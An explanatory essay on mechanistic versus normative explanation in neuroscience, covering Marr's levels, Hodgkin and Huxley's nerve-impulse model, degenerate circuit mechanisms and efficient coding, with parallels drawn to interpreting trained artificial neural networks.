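# Normative and mechanistic explanation in neuroscience, and what each offers the interpretation of neural networks

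## What do mechanistic and normative theories each explain?

Mechanistic models in neuroscience explain how a neural system works. They describe its parts and how those parts together produce what an experimenter observes. Normative theories explain why the system is built as it is, usually by showing that the design best serves some objective within the limits the animal faces.

The same division now matters for artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. A network's inner workings come from training rather than being written by hand, and interpretability is the study of those workings. Researchers can examine a network's parts, as a physiologist would, or try to derive what must be inside it from the task it was trained to do. Neuroscientists have used both approaches for more than half a century to study the brain, which is harder to inspect.

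### Neurons and spikes

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. At rest, its membrane keeps the inside roughly 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the inside voltage, and if it rises past a threshold, it shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the cell's fibre towards other neurons. Dayan and Abbott write in their textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2000) that neurons are remarkable among the cells of the body for their ability to send signals quickly over large distances. A neuron's spikes are nearly identical, so their number and timing carry the information. Many theories model only the firing rate, which is the number of spikes per second. A pattern of activity that encodes something, such as the position of an edge in an image, is called a representation.

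### What, how and why

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. Each fires when the animal is in a particular spot. In *On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience*, Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) use these cells to separate three questions: what the phenomenon is, how it arises, and why it exists. They credit this division to Dayan and Abbott. A descriptive model answers the "what" question. For example, an equation that gives a cell's firing rate at each position in a room compactly summarizes the recordings, but does not explain what causes the firing.

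To explain how a hippocampal cell comes to fire in a specific place, a modeller starts from the inputs that reach the cell from other regions, the wiring within the hippocampus, and the processing inside the neuron. If the mechanistic model is right, place-specific firing follows from the interaction of these parts, as do predictions about what will happen when an experimenter damages or stimulates one of them.

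A normative theory of the same cells begins with the animal's need to know where it is. The modeller specifies a navigation task, works out which code for position would best suit the task, and compares that code with the recordings. "Normative" here refers to a standard of good performance, not a moral standard. Some neuroscientists prefer the term "interpretive", and Schwartz (2016), in a set of course slides titled *Computational Neuroscience*, uses both terms for the same kind of model.

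The two kinds of explanation also run in opposite directions. Gerstner, Sprekeler and Deco (2012), in *Theory and Simulation in Neuroscience*, distinguish bottom-up work, which goes from small parts to large-scale effects, from top-down work, which goes from a target function to the properties of components. Levenstein and colleagues give the example of the hypothalamus, which helps keep body temperature steady. Researchers can describe it as a circuit of connected neurons or as a thermostat. Those using a mechanistic model show how the circuit produces thermostat-like behaviour. Those using a normative model start from the need for a steady temperature and explain why the circuit contains a negative feedback loop, in which a rise in temperature sets off a response that lowers it.

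Nothing in an equation fixes which question it answers. Consider the simplest model of a neuron's voltage V when no input arrives:

τ · dV/dt = −V + V_rest

The left side contains the rate at which the voltage changes, and V_rest is the resting voltage. The voltage drifts back to rest at a pace set by the time constant τ. If τ is 10 milliseconds, a disturbance of 10 millivolts shrinks to about 3.7 millivolts after 10 milliseconds. Adding an input current and a rule that the cell spikes at a threshold and then resets gives the integrate-and-fire model. Levenstein and colleagues point out that a researcher can use this model descriptively, to summarize how a membrane's voltage moves, or mechanistically, to explain how a neuron turns input into output spikes. Even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, now a standard example of a mechanistic model, was first called an empirical description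 by its inventors.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, divided explanation differently. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires answers at three levels, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what a device does and why. Marr's cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and should leave the price of anything else unchanged. The total should be the same whatever order the goods are in, and whether they are paid for together or in two piles. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall. According to Marr, it is a mathematical theorem that these conditions define addition.

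These conditions do not single out addition. The rule that turns prices a and b into the cube root of a³ + b³ also meets all of them, and it would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. Ruling it out takes a further condition, for instance that adding a penny to any price adds a penny to the bill. The gap does no harm in the case of the cash register, since everyone knows what a bill should be. But it matters a good deal for a brain or a trained network, where several quite different designs can satisfy a list of requirements that looks complete.

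The algorithmic level describes how the device gets from input to output, including how it represents numbers and which steps it follows. A typical register uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost ones first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. It could have used another representation, such as binary, which makes powers of two easy to recognize and powers of ten hard, the reverse of decimal.

The implementation level is the physical machinery. A child adding with a pencil may use the same carrying procedure as the cash register with its transistors. Marr also describes a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to play noughts and crosses without ever losing.

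Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", so some phenomena need an explanation at only one or two of them. An afterimage, the patch that lingers after one stares at a light bulb, comes mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. The brain presumably contains a network with two stable states, but describing only this network leaves out the fact that the drawing has two equally plausible interpretations as a solid object.

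### Why the two schemes do not line up

Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why, so it is too simple to call that level normative and the lower two mechanistic. Levenstein and colleagues come close to doing so when they describe the computational level as a normative statement of a goal. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators discuss only the "what". Their example is a group of brainstem neurons that helps to hold the eyes in position. These neurons receive signals that encode the eye's velocity and produce signals that encode its position, so the "what" is integration, or summing velocity over time. The "why" lies outside the brain. The position of a real eye is the integral of its velocity, so a circuit that computed anything else would send the eyes to the wrong place.

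Algorithms are harder to classify because they can appear in either kind of theory. A mechanistic model describes the carrying procedure step by step to explain how the cash register arrived at 742. But the procedure itself can also need explaining, since the register could instead count upwards one penny at a time. A normative theory explains why it carries digits, with speed as the objective and the available hardware as a constraint: carrying takes three or four steps, while counting would take hundreds. In an earlier scheme of four levels, Marr (1976) wrote in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms available.

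Bechtel and Shagrir insist that Marr's levels are levels of analysis. Treating them as levels of size, with molecules at the bottom and behaviour at the top, is a further misreading, because one can ask all three of Marr's questions about a single neuron or a whole visual system.

### The general form of a normative theory

Normative theories of neurons differ in subject but mostly share one mathematical skeleton. Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, writes it out for the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. The theorist proposes an objective, identifies the properties of the neuron that bear on it, calculates which values of those properties would perform best, and then compares the calculated values with real ones. In symbols:

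θ_best = the θ that maximizes ⟨ U(θ; r, s) − λ · C(θ; r, s) ⟩

Here s is a stimulus, such as a natural image, and r is the neuron's response, such as a firing rate. θ stands for the neuron's adjustable properties, such as which part of the visual field it responds to and how steeply. U measures how well the neuron meets the objective, C is a penalty for something such as energy use, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The angle brackets denote an average over stimuli and responses, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the animal's natural surroundings.

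The formula has four ingredients. The input distribution gives the stimuli the animal meets and how often it meets them. The encoding model is the assumed form of the neuron, including its noise, with θ left unspecified. The constraints limit the solution, either through the cost term or by restricting the number of neurons in the encoding model. The objective, U, is the most speculative of the four. Some theorists have proposed a narrow task, such as detecting prey in the case of the frog's eye. Others have proposed a general one, such as transmitting as much information as possible, which is the idea behind efficient coding.

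A toy case shows what the formula yields. Let the stimulus vary along a bell curve with variance 1, and let the neuron multiply it by a gain g and add bell-curve noise that also has variance 1. The response then carries ½ log₂(1 + g²) bits of information about the stimulus. Let the energy cost be g². A larger gain lifts the signal further above the noise but costs more, and setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

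g² = 1 / (2λ ln 2) − 1

When the penalty on energy use is small, with λ = 0.1, the best gain is about 2.5. At λ = 0.4 it is about 0.9. Above roughly λ = 0.72, the right-hand side is negative and it is best for the neuron to stay silent.

Młynarski holds that a close match between such a prediction and a real neuron can count as evidence that evolution and development have guided the system towards the proposed objective. This evidence is weaker the more freedom the theorist had to fit the prediction to the data. In the toy case, a theorist who chose λ after measuring the neuron could reproduce any gain, so the match would provide no evidence for the objective. The match starts to count as evidence when the theorist obtains λ independently, for example by measuring the energy a spike uses, or when a single value of λ correctly predicts many different measurements.

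### Artificial networks in the same terms

An artificial neural network is a set of arithmetic operations described in terms borrowed from the brain. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design as units joined by directed links, each with a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its link and adds up the results. With inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2. A simple rule, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero, then turns the sum into the unit's activation, which the unit passes on. Activations correspond roughly to the firing rates of neurons, and weights to the strengths of the connections between them. Most such networks have no equivalent of a membrane voltage or a single spike. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with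 every input.

Training is the search for good weights, and the training loss is a number that measures how badly the network is doing. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. In base 2, a probability of one half costs 1, a probability of one quarter costs 2, and certainty costs nothing. Gradient descent is the standard way to bring this number down. For every weight, the training program calculates the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

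new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

The program repeats this over many batches of data. Modern language models have billions of weights or more, and engineers routinely train them on trillions of tokens.

Each ingredient of a normative theory has a counterpart in a trained neural network. The training data are the input distribution. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and links before any weight has a value, is the encoding model, and the weights take the place of θ. The training loss is the objective with the sign reversed, since engineers minimize a loss where Młynarski maximizes a utility. The constraints are the limited number of units and weights and, in many networks, a penalty on large weights, which enters the sum with its own λ. An optimization-based explanation of a network derives its representation from these ingredients. Anyone attempting one has an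 advantage over the neuroscientist, because the network's objective was written down by the people who built it. The formula does not specify how the system reaches the best solution, or whether it does. Gradient descent can stop short of the minimum, and where many settings of the weights achieve the same loss, the starting point and the learning rule determine which one the network ends up with, so the derivation has to include the learning rule.

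### Optimal, optimized and used

Suppose a physiologist measures a gain of 2.5 in a neuron like the one in the toy case, and suppose λ is 0.1. The neuron then has the best possible gain for that objective and that cost. It doesn't follow that a process of optimization produced the gain. The gain might depend on the size of the cell, and the cell might be that size for reasons of growth unrelated to information. Nor does it follow that the rest of the brain uses the information. The neurons that receive the signal might register only whether the cell fired at all, leaving most of the transmitted bits unused.

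To show that a property is optimal, a theorist needs to calculate that no alternative does better, given a particular objective and set of constraints. Whether the property is optimal doesn't depend on how it arose.

To say that a property arose through optimization is to make a claim about its history. Biologists usually mean optimization by natural selection, but Levenstein and colleagues list other processes, including learning, markets and the physical forces that shape a honeycomb into hexagons. Each has limits. Evolution does not guarantee an optimum, because genetic change cannot reach every possible design. Selection can also preserve a trait that did not arise through optimization. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette gives the example of mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. On the prevailing view, they descend from free-living cells that other cells captured.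 Selection kept this partnership, but Brette thinks optimization poorly describes how it came about. He finds the idea more helpful for narrow problems, such as how much energy a nerve fibre uses to carry a spike. Even there, he cautions that an efficient fibre is better than a wasteful one if all else is equal, and in practice some other things must differ.

Whether a system uses a pattern of activity depends on what that pattern causes inside the system. The heart is a product of selection, but the sound it makes is a by-product that does nothing to move the blood. A pattern in a network's activations can also be a by-product, present because training shaped something else, with no effect on the later units that produce the output. A researcher can test for this with a causal intervention, changing the activity and observing what happens to later activity or behaviour. Calculating the optimum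 or examining the training record cannot settle the question. Griffiths and colleagues note that interventions on internal representations are impractical in people, but in an artificial network a researcher can overwrite any activation and run the same input again.

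## How did Hodgkin and Huxley explain the nerve impulse?

In 1952 two Cambridge physiologists, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, published equations for the electric current that crosses the membrane of a nerve fibre. They derived the equations from experiments in which the fibre could not produce an impulse, then used them to calculate what an impulse should look like. The calculated impulse closely resembled a real one.

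### Measuring the current

Ions, which are electrically charged atoms or molecules, carry the current. Potassium ions are more concentrated inside a neuron than outside, and sodium ions are more concentrated outside. In 1902 Julius Bernstein proposed that the resting membrane lets only potassium through. The potassium that leaks out carries positive charge with it, leaving the inside negative. Bernstein thought the membrane lost this selectivity during an impulse, which would bring the voltage to about zero. But in 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley found that the inside of a squid's nerve fibre becomes positive during an impulse. Huxley (2002) recalls in *From overshoot to voltage clamp* that the four explanations they published in 1945 were all wrong.

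The correct explanation was that sodium rushes into the fibre. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz reported in 1949 that impulses shrank when they lowered the sodium in the seawater around the fibre, and disappeared when they removed it. To find out how the membrane lets sodium in, Hodgkin and Huxley had to break a feedback loop in which voltage changes the membrane's permeability, permeability changes the current, and the current changes the voltage. *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (Brown, 2022) describes how they did this with the voltage clamp, a device that George Marmont had invented in the United States. The squid giant axon is about half a millimetre wide, so they could slide two wires along the inside. One wire measured the voltage, and the other supplied whatever current would hold it at a value they chose. With the voltage constant over more than a centimetre of fibre, no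 current went into charging the membrane and none flowed along the axon, so the current they supplied matched the flow of ions through the membrane.

When they raised the voltage by 65 millivolts, current flowed inward briefly and then turned into an outward current that lasted as long as the step. To identify the early current, they used the fact that each ion has an equilibrium potential, the voltage at which the electrical force on it cancels its tendency to diffuse. For sodium and potassium in a squid axon at room temperature, this is

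E = 58 · log₁₀(concentration outside ÷ concentration inside) millivolts

The current carried by an ion changes direction at the ion's equilibrium potential, which is about +49 millivolts for an ion seven times as concentrated outside the cell as inside. If sodium carried the early current, cutting the sodium in the seawater to a tenth should lower the reversal point by 58 millivolts. The measured shift was close to that.

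They then separated the two currents by comparing records in normal and low-sodium seawater. They assumed that the potassium current was the same in both, and that the sodium current differed only by a constant factor k, which they could estimate from the first moments of each record, before the potassium current had begun. If I is the total in normal seawater and I′ the total in low-sodium seawater, then

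I_Na = (I − I′) / (1 − k)

If k is 0.2 and the two totals at some instant are −1.0 and −0.1 milliamperes per square centimetre, with inward current negative, then the sodium current in normal seawater is −1.125 and the potassium current is +0.125.

### From currents to equations

Dividing an ion's current by the distance between the voltage and that ion's equilibrium potential gives the membrane's conductance for the ion, a measure of how easily it passes. After a step up in voltage, the potassium conductance rose slowly at first, then faster, then levelled off. After a step back down, it fell at once along a simple exponential curve. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, reproduced both shapes by making the conductance proportional to the fourth power of a variable n, which lies between 0 and 1 and obeys

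dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

They offered a physical picture for this equation. Potassium can cross the membrane only where four particles are all in the right position. The chance that a given particle is in that position is n, and α and β are the rates at which particles move into and out of it. All four must be in place before a path opens, which explains the slow start, but the path closes when any one of them leaves.

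The rates depend on voltage. In the modern convention, which Brown uses, V is the inside voltage relative to the outside. The 1952 paper measures it from rest with the opposite sign. At 6.3 °C the fitted rates, per millisecond, are

α = 0.01(V + 55) / (1 − e^(−(V + 55)/10)) and β = 0.125 e^(−(V + 65)/80)

At the resting voltage of −65 millivolts, n settles at 0.32, so the potassium conductance is 1 per cent of its maximum. At 0 millivolts, n settles at 0.91 and reaches that value more than three times as fast, raising the conductance to 68 per cent of its maximum.

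The sodium conductance rises and then falls even while the voltage stays up, so it needed two variables. One of them, m, acts like n but several times faster, and the conductance depends on its cube. The other, h, falls when the voltage rises and shuts the conductance off, a process called inactivation. Each has its own pair of fitted rates. The full equation adds up the currents through one square centimetre of membrane:

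I = C · dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − E_K) + G_Na m³h(V − E_Na) + G_L(V − E_L)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | total current through the membrane | zero after a brief shock, if the whole membrane has the same voltage |
| C | capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount | 1 µF/cm² |
| G_K, G_Na | largest possible potassium and sodium conductances | 36 and 120 mS/cm² |
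| G_L | constant conductance for a small leak of other ions | 0.3 mS/cm² |
| E_K, E_Na, E_L | voltages at which each current is zero | −77, +50 and −54.4 mV |
| n, m | activation of the potassium and sodium conductances | 0 to 1 |
| h | fraction of the sodium conductance not inactivated | 0 to 1 |

### One impulse through the equations

At rest, m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6. With these values, the equation gives an outward potassium current of 4.4 microamperes per square centimetre. Inward currents of 1.2 from sodium and 3.2 from leak balance it, so the voltage stays constant.

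If a brief shock raises the voltage to −50 millivolts, the gating variables have no time to change at first, so the sodium current is still tiny. The potassium and leak currents together carry about 11 microamperes outward, and the voltage starts to fall. But m adjusts within about 0.4 milliseconds, and at −50 millivolts it would settle at 0.25, nearly five times its resting value. Since the sodium conductance depends on the cube of m, it would grow about a hundredfold, and the sodium current would exceed 100 microamperes, ten times the outward currents. The inflow raises the voltage, which raises m further, and the voltage climbs steeply towards sodium's equilibrium potential.

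Near the peak, m adjusts in about 0.14 milliseconds, while h and n take about 1 millisecond. This lag creates the impulse, because sodium rushes in before h falls and blocks it and before n rises and lets potassium out. The potassium current then brings the voltage down past its resting value, towards −77 millivolts. For some milliseconds afterwards, h remains low and n remains high. During this refractory period, a second shock produces a small impulse or none.

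Calculating this meant updating V, m, h and n by hand, in steps as short as a hundredth of a millisecond. A travelling impulse was harder to calculate because current also flows along the inside of the fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley had to guess the impulse's speed and run the calculation. The calculated voltage returned to rest only if the speed was correct. Otherwise, it diverged towards plus or minus infinity. According to Brown, this took three weeks.

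### The predictions

The calculated speed of the impulse was 18.8 metres per second. This was 11 per cent below the 21.2 that Hodgkin and Huxley measured in the fibre whose radius, internal resistance and capacitance they had used in the calculation. The calculated threshold was about 6 millivolts above rest, compared with about 8 in the experiments. The calculated membrane conductance at the peak ranged from 31 to 53 millisiemens per square centimetre, depending on conditions. Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis had measured about 40 in 1939.

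The model also accounted for impulses that begin without anything pushing the voltage above rest. If an experimenter holds the membrane well below its resting voltage and then releases it, the axon often fires. In the equations, a low voltage reduces n and raises h. When the voltage returns to rest, less potassium current than usual opposes the sodium current, and more sodium conductance is available. The calculated voltage then rose into a full impulse.

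The model's calculated peak, however, was too sharp, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced mainly to the potassium equation. A fifth or sixth power of n might have reproduced the initial delay better, but they thought the improvement too small to justify the complication. The model also overestimated the exchange of potassium during each impulse, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

These results are strong evidence because Hodgkin and Huxley took all the constants from clamped axons and adjusted none of them to improve the match with unclamped ones. Such adjustments would have been hard to make, since in most cases they could not tell in advance how changing one equation would alter the calculated impulse. The theorist in the previous section's toy case chose λ after measuring the neuron, and so had no such safeguard against fitting the model to the result. But the test is of the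 conductances, so any other equations that gave the same conductances would also have passed it.

### What did the model explain?

Hodgkin and Huxley made this last point themselves, writing that equations of a very different form could probably have fitted the clamp data equally well, and that the success of their own equations was no evidence for the moving particles. But in the next paragraph they called the permeability changes "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated. Philosophers have argued over the two passages ever since.

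The philosopher Carl Craver builds on the first in *When mechanistic models explain*. He compares the gating equations to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted where the planets would appear without showing why they move. The equations give the timing of changes in the membrane's conductance but don't identify what in the membrane causes them. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who pointed out that a table of numbers could have replaced the equations. In Craver's view, Hodgkin and Huxley modelled the impulse in 1952, but it was explained only when later researchers discovered ion channels, the proteins that the ions pass through. He allows that the equations, together with what physiologists already knew about membranes and ions, gave a partial explanation.

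Arnon Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that leaving out the molecules was a useful abstraction. In his reading, the model rests on a minimal picture in which the membrane contains many separate gates, each either open or shut. In this picture, each gate opens at random, independently of the others, with a probability that depends on voltage. If 10,000 such gates each have a 30 per cent chance of being open, about 3,000 will be open at any moment, give or take 50 or so. Random events in single molecules can therefore add up to the smooth conductance of a whole axon, whatever the gates are made of.

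Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this account. They had first supposed that a negatively charged molecule carried sodium across the membrane, and this fitted the sodium current 0.2 milliseconds after a step in voltage. But the carriers' own movement should have produced a large outward current before the inward one, and they recorded none. Temperature also strongly affected how fast the sodium conductance rose but had little effect on its maximum, as would be expected if warmth speeds up the gates without changing their number.

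Other philosophers have defended the model. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that it is causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. In *Where Neuroscience Meets Physics*, Marcel Weber holds that the model is explanatory even though it was fitted to data and rests on false assumptions about mechanism. One of his reasons is that the model is modular, meaning roughly that one can change one part without changing the others. For instance, setting G_Na to zero shows what happens when a poison such as tetrodotoxin, found in pufferfish, blocks the sodium current.

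Experiments later settled much of the factual question. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels with the patch clamp, a glass pipette sealed against a tiny piece of membrane. Levy describes sodium channel recordings, published by Fred Sigworth and Neher in 1980, in which each channel switched abruptly and at random between open and shut. The sum of several hundred records looked like the smooth current of a whole cell. This confirmed the picture of independent gates before anyone knew a channel's structure.

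Structural studies supported some of the 1952 speculations and refuted others. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* dates the first potassium channel crystals to 1998, in Roderick MacKinnon's laboratory. The channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, which is consistent with the fourth power of n. Contrary to what Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined, the subunits do not cross from one side of the membrane to the other. The channel is a water-filled passage that twists open, and in some channels a ball on a flexible chain swings in to plug it.

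Craver and Levy disagree less than it seems, because they have different questions in mind. One is why an axon with voltage-dependent conductances fires impulses, which the 1952 model answers. The other is why the conductances depend on voltage, and on this the model provided only clues. For example, the steepness with which sodium conductance rises with voltage implied that whatever opens the gate carries about six elementary charges, an estimate that Levy notes turned out to be accurate. Someone who wants to know how a mutation in a channel gene will affect the impulse still needs a molecular answer to the second question first.

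### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which is a difficulty even when modellers agree on the form of the equations. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied a small circuit that drives a rhythmic movement in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They built a three-cell model of it with Hodgkin–Huxley-type conductances, and simulated more than 20 million versions with different conductances and connection strengths. More than 400,000 versions, about 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range they had measured in real lobsters. Some of these had almost identical rhythms but very different conductances and connections.

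A modeller who had found only one of these versions could easily have concluded that it was the mechanism. The rhythm alone cannot show which version is right, and two healthy lobsters may well have different ones. An experimenter can tell them apart only by measuring the conductances directly, or by disturbing the circuit, for example by blocking one type of channel, and seeing which versions respond as the animal does.

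The danger is greater with deep neural networks, artificial networks with several layers of units, because they have many more adjustable parameters. The retina provides an example. If a light flashes at regular intervals and then stops, some of the ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, respond to the missing flash. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, recount two attempts to explain this. Tanaka and colleagues (2019) found that a deep network could predict this response. They separated the contributions of the network's components to its output, and inferred that the response might arise where several types of bipolar cell, each with its own timing, converge on the same ganglion cell. Bipolar cells carry signals from the light-sensitive cells to ganglion cells.

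Ebert and colleagues (2024) found a different mechanism, in which a correctly timed response depends on an amacrine cell, a type of cell that forms sideways connections in the retina. Its inhibitory connections weaken with repeated use. The deep network had given the right response, but its components were a poor guide to the cells responsible. Virgili and Marre take this as a warning that a network can reproduce a phenomenon and still mislead researchers about the mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley had refused to infer a mechanism from their gating variables. A modeller who wants to make such an inference needs separate evidence that the parts of the model correspond to parts of the cell or circuit.

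### Using the model to ask why

A mechanistic model can also serve a normative theory, because a theorist can use it to calculate how well the system would work if its parts were different. Hodgkin did this in *The optimum density of sodium channels in an unmyelinated nerve* (1975). Adding sodium channels to an axon increases the inward current, which speeds up the impulse. But each channel contains charges that have to move before it opens, and moving them takes current, as if the membrane had a larger capacitance. In the 1952 model, a larger capacitance slows the impulse, so beyond a certain density, adding channels slows it overall. Hodgkin calculated the density that gives the highest speed, and it was of the same order as the density in real squid axons, some hundreds of channels per square micrometre.

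Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger (2009) considered energy instead, in *Energy-Efficient Action Potentials in Hippocampal Mossy Fibers*. After an impulse, the cell must use energy to pump out the sodium that came in. Raising the voltage of a typical membrane by 100 millivolts takes at least about 6,000 sodium ions per square micrometre. Any sodium that enters while potassium is already leaving is largely wasted, because the two currents cancel. Earlier estimates of the brain's energy use, based on the squid axon, had assumed that an impulse takes in four times the minimum amount of sodium. In thin fibres from the rat hippocampus, the researchers found that it takes in only 1.3 times the minimum, because the sodium current stops quickly and the potassium current starts late, so the two barely overlap.

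## What did efficient coding predict about sensory neurons, and what held up?

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural stimuli as their limits allow. It concerns the information in impulses, whereas Hodgkin's calculation of the best density of sodium channels concerned how fast an impulse travels. The hypothesis has given neuroscientists some of their most exact normative predictions.

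### Redundancy

Efficient coding began with the observation that much of what reaches the senses is redundant. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, demonstrated this with a guessing game. He divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on the corner of a desk into 4,000 cells, each white, black or brown. Subjects went through the cells row by row, guessing each one's colour until they were right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors. The six subjects made between 13 and 26, mostly at the edges of objects and at corners, because elsewhere they could predict a cell's colour from the cells before it. Attneave estimated that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits of information, compared with the 6,340 bits that 4,000 three-coloured cells can hold. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. He proposed that a major function of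 perception is to remove some of this redundancy.

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, applied the idea to neurons. He compared physiologists studying the senses to someone examining a wing without knowing that birds fly. His suggestion for what sensory neurons are for was that they recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused:

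redundancy = 1 − (information carried ÷ capacity)

A nerve that could carry 100 bits a second but carries only 40 has a redundancy of 0.6. Fitting the same 40 bits into a nerve with a capacity of 50 would reduce the redundancy to 0.2.

The same paper contains a rival idea, which Barlow based on the frog. Sensory neurons might detect "passwords", stimuli of special importance to the animal, and reject everything else. For a frog, one such stimulus is a small moving object it might snap at. Barlow thought both ideas could be true.

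A code can be redundant in two ways. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, illustrates both with written English. An alphabet of 27 symbols, including the space, could carry about 4.75 bits per letter. Because English uses E far more often than Z, the figure drops to about 4.0. Letters also help predict one another, as T predicts H, which lowers it to about 1.4. Similarly, a neuron wastes capacity if it uses some response levels much more than others, and a group of neurons wastes capacity if their responses are correlated.

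### A test in the fly's eye

The first famous test examined how a single neuron uses its response levels. In a fly's eye, the light-sensitive cells pass their signals to large monopolar cells, which respond to contrast. The contrast of a point is (I − I₀)/I₀, where I is its brightness and I₀ is the average brightness around it. Each large monopolar cell responds with a graded voltage that has a fixed range. If the cell is too sensitive, moderate contrasts push it to its limit and stronger ones produce the same response, while if it is not sensitive enough, most contrasts fall within a small part of its range.

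Suppose the cell has N distinguishable response levels and, in bright light, almost no noise. Each contrast then produces one definite level, so the information that the response carries is just the entropy of the response,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the fraction of the time that the cell spends at level i. This sum reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all levels are equally common. Now let g(c) be the response to contrast c, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P(c) be the probability density of contrasts in nature. Contrasts between c and c + dc occur with probability P(c) dc, and they take up a share g′(c) dc of the response range. For all levels to be equally common, these two quantities must be equal at every contrast. Since no contrast is below −1, this gives

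g′(c) = P(c), and so g(c) = ∫ P(c′) dc′ from −1 to c

The response to a contrast should therefore equal the fraction of natural contrasts below it. A statistician would call this curve the cumulative distribution.

Suppose 10 per cent of contrasts lie between −1 and −0.5, 40 per cent between −0.5 and 0, 40 per cent between 0 and 0.5, and 10 per cent between 0.5 and 1, spread evenly within each band. A cell with four response levels, one for each band, carries 1.72 bits. Moving the boundaries to −0.31, 0 and 0.31 makes each level cover a quarter of all contrasts and raises this to 2 bits. With many levels, the best response curve is steep in the middle, rising from 0.1 at a contrast of −0.5 to 0.5 at 0 and 0.9 at 0.5.

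Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested this prediction on real cells. According to Atick, Laughlin measured contrasts along horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, and calculated their cumulative distribution. He then recorded from blowfly cells while suddenly brightening or dimming the light. The averaged responses lay close to the cumulative curve. After he scaled the responses to their full range, the predicted shape depended only on his measurements of the scenery, with no parameter fitted to the neuron. In this respect, the test was as strict as that of Hodgkin and Huxley, who took their constants from clamped axons and used them to predict the behavior of unclamped ones.

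### Was information the right objective?

The match was close but not exact, and the small discrepancy may mean that the cells serve an objective other than maximizing information. The code that carries the most information does not always lead to the best decisions. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) gives the example of two students taking a test with four choices per question. The first can always rule out two wrong choices but has to guess between the other two. The second picks the right answer 80 per cent of the time but, when that answer is wrong, has no idea which of the other three is right. The first student has slightly more information per question, 1 bit compared with 0.96, but scores only 50 per cent, while the second scores 80.

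Park and Pillow therefore penalized each error in proportion to its size raised to a power p. As p approaches zero, the best code maximizes information. For a cell with many response levels, the slope of the best curve is proportional to P(c)^(1/(1 + p)). With p = ½, the slope is proportional to P(c)^(2/3), which leaves more of the response range for rare contrasts. In the example above, the response at a contrast of −0.5 would rise from 0.10 to 0.14. When Park and Pillow reanalysed Laughlin's measurements, maximizing information gave a typical error of 0.051 on the scale from 0 to 1. Setting p to ½ reduced this to 0.015, the smallest error among the values they tried.

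They selected p by comparing the curves with the cell's responses, so their fit is weaker evidence for their objective than a prediction made in advance would have been. But *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023) derives the same curve from the assumption that a fly repeatedly chooses between two items, such as flowers, whose value rises in proportion to their contrast. The code that loses the least reward in these choices has no adjustable parameter, and it fits Laughlin's data almost perfectly. Schaffner and colleagues nevertheless call the result anecdotal, since nobody knows how contrast relates to reward for a blowfly. They also cite an earlier estimate that p = ½ fits the cells best, so this was not a blind prediction. Laughlin's data clearly show that the cell's response curve is close to the distribution of natural contrasts,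 but they are much weaker evidence for any particular objective that would explain it.

*First-order visual interneurons distribute distinct contrast and luminance information* reports that two types of large monopolar cell in fruit flies, L1 and L2, have different contrast curves. L1's curve is steeper and reaches its limit at lower contrasts. The same distribution of contrasts cannot by itself predict two different curves, so theorists have to assume that the two types differ in their objectives or constraints.

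### Neighbouring cells and noise

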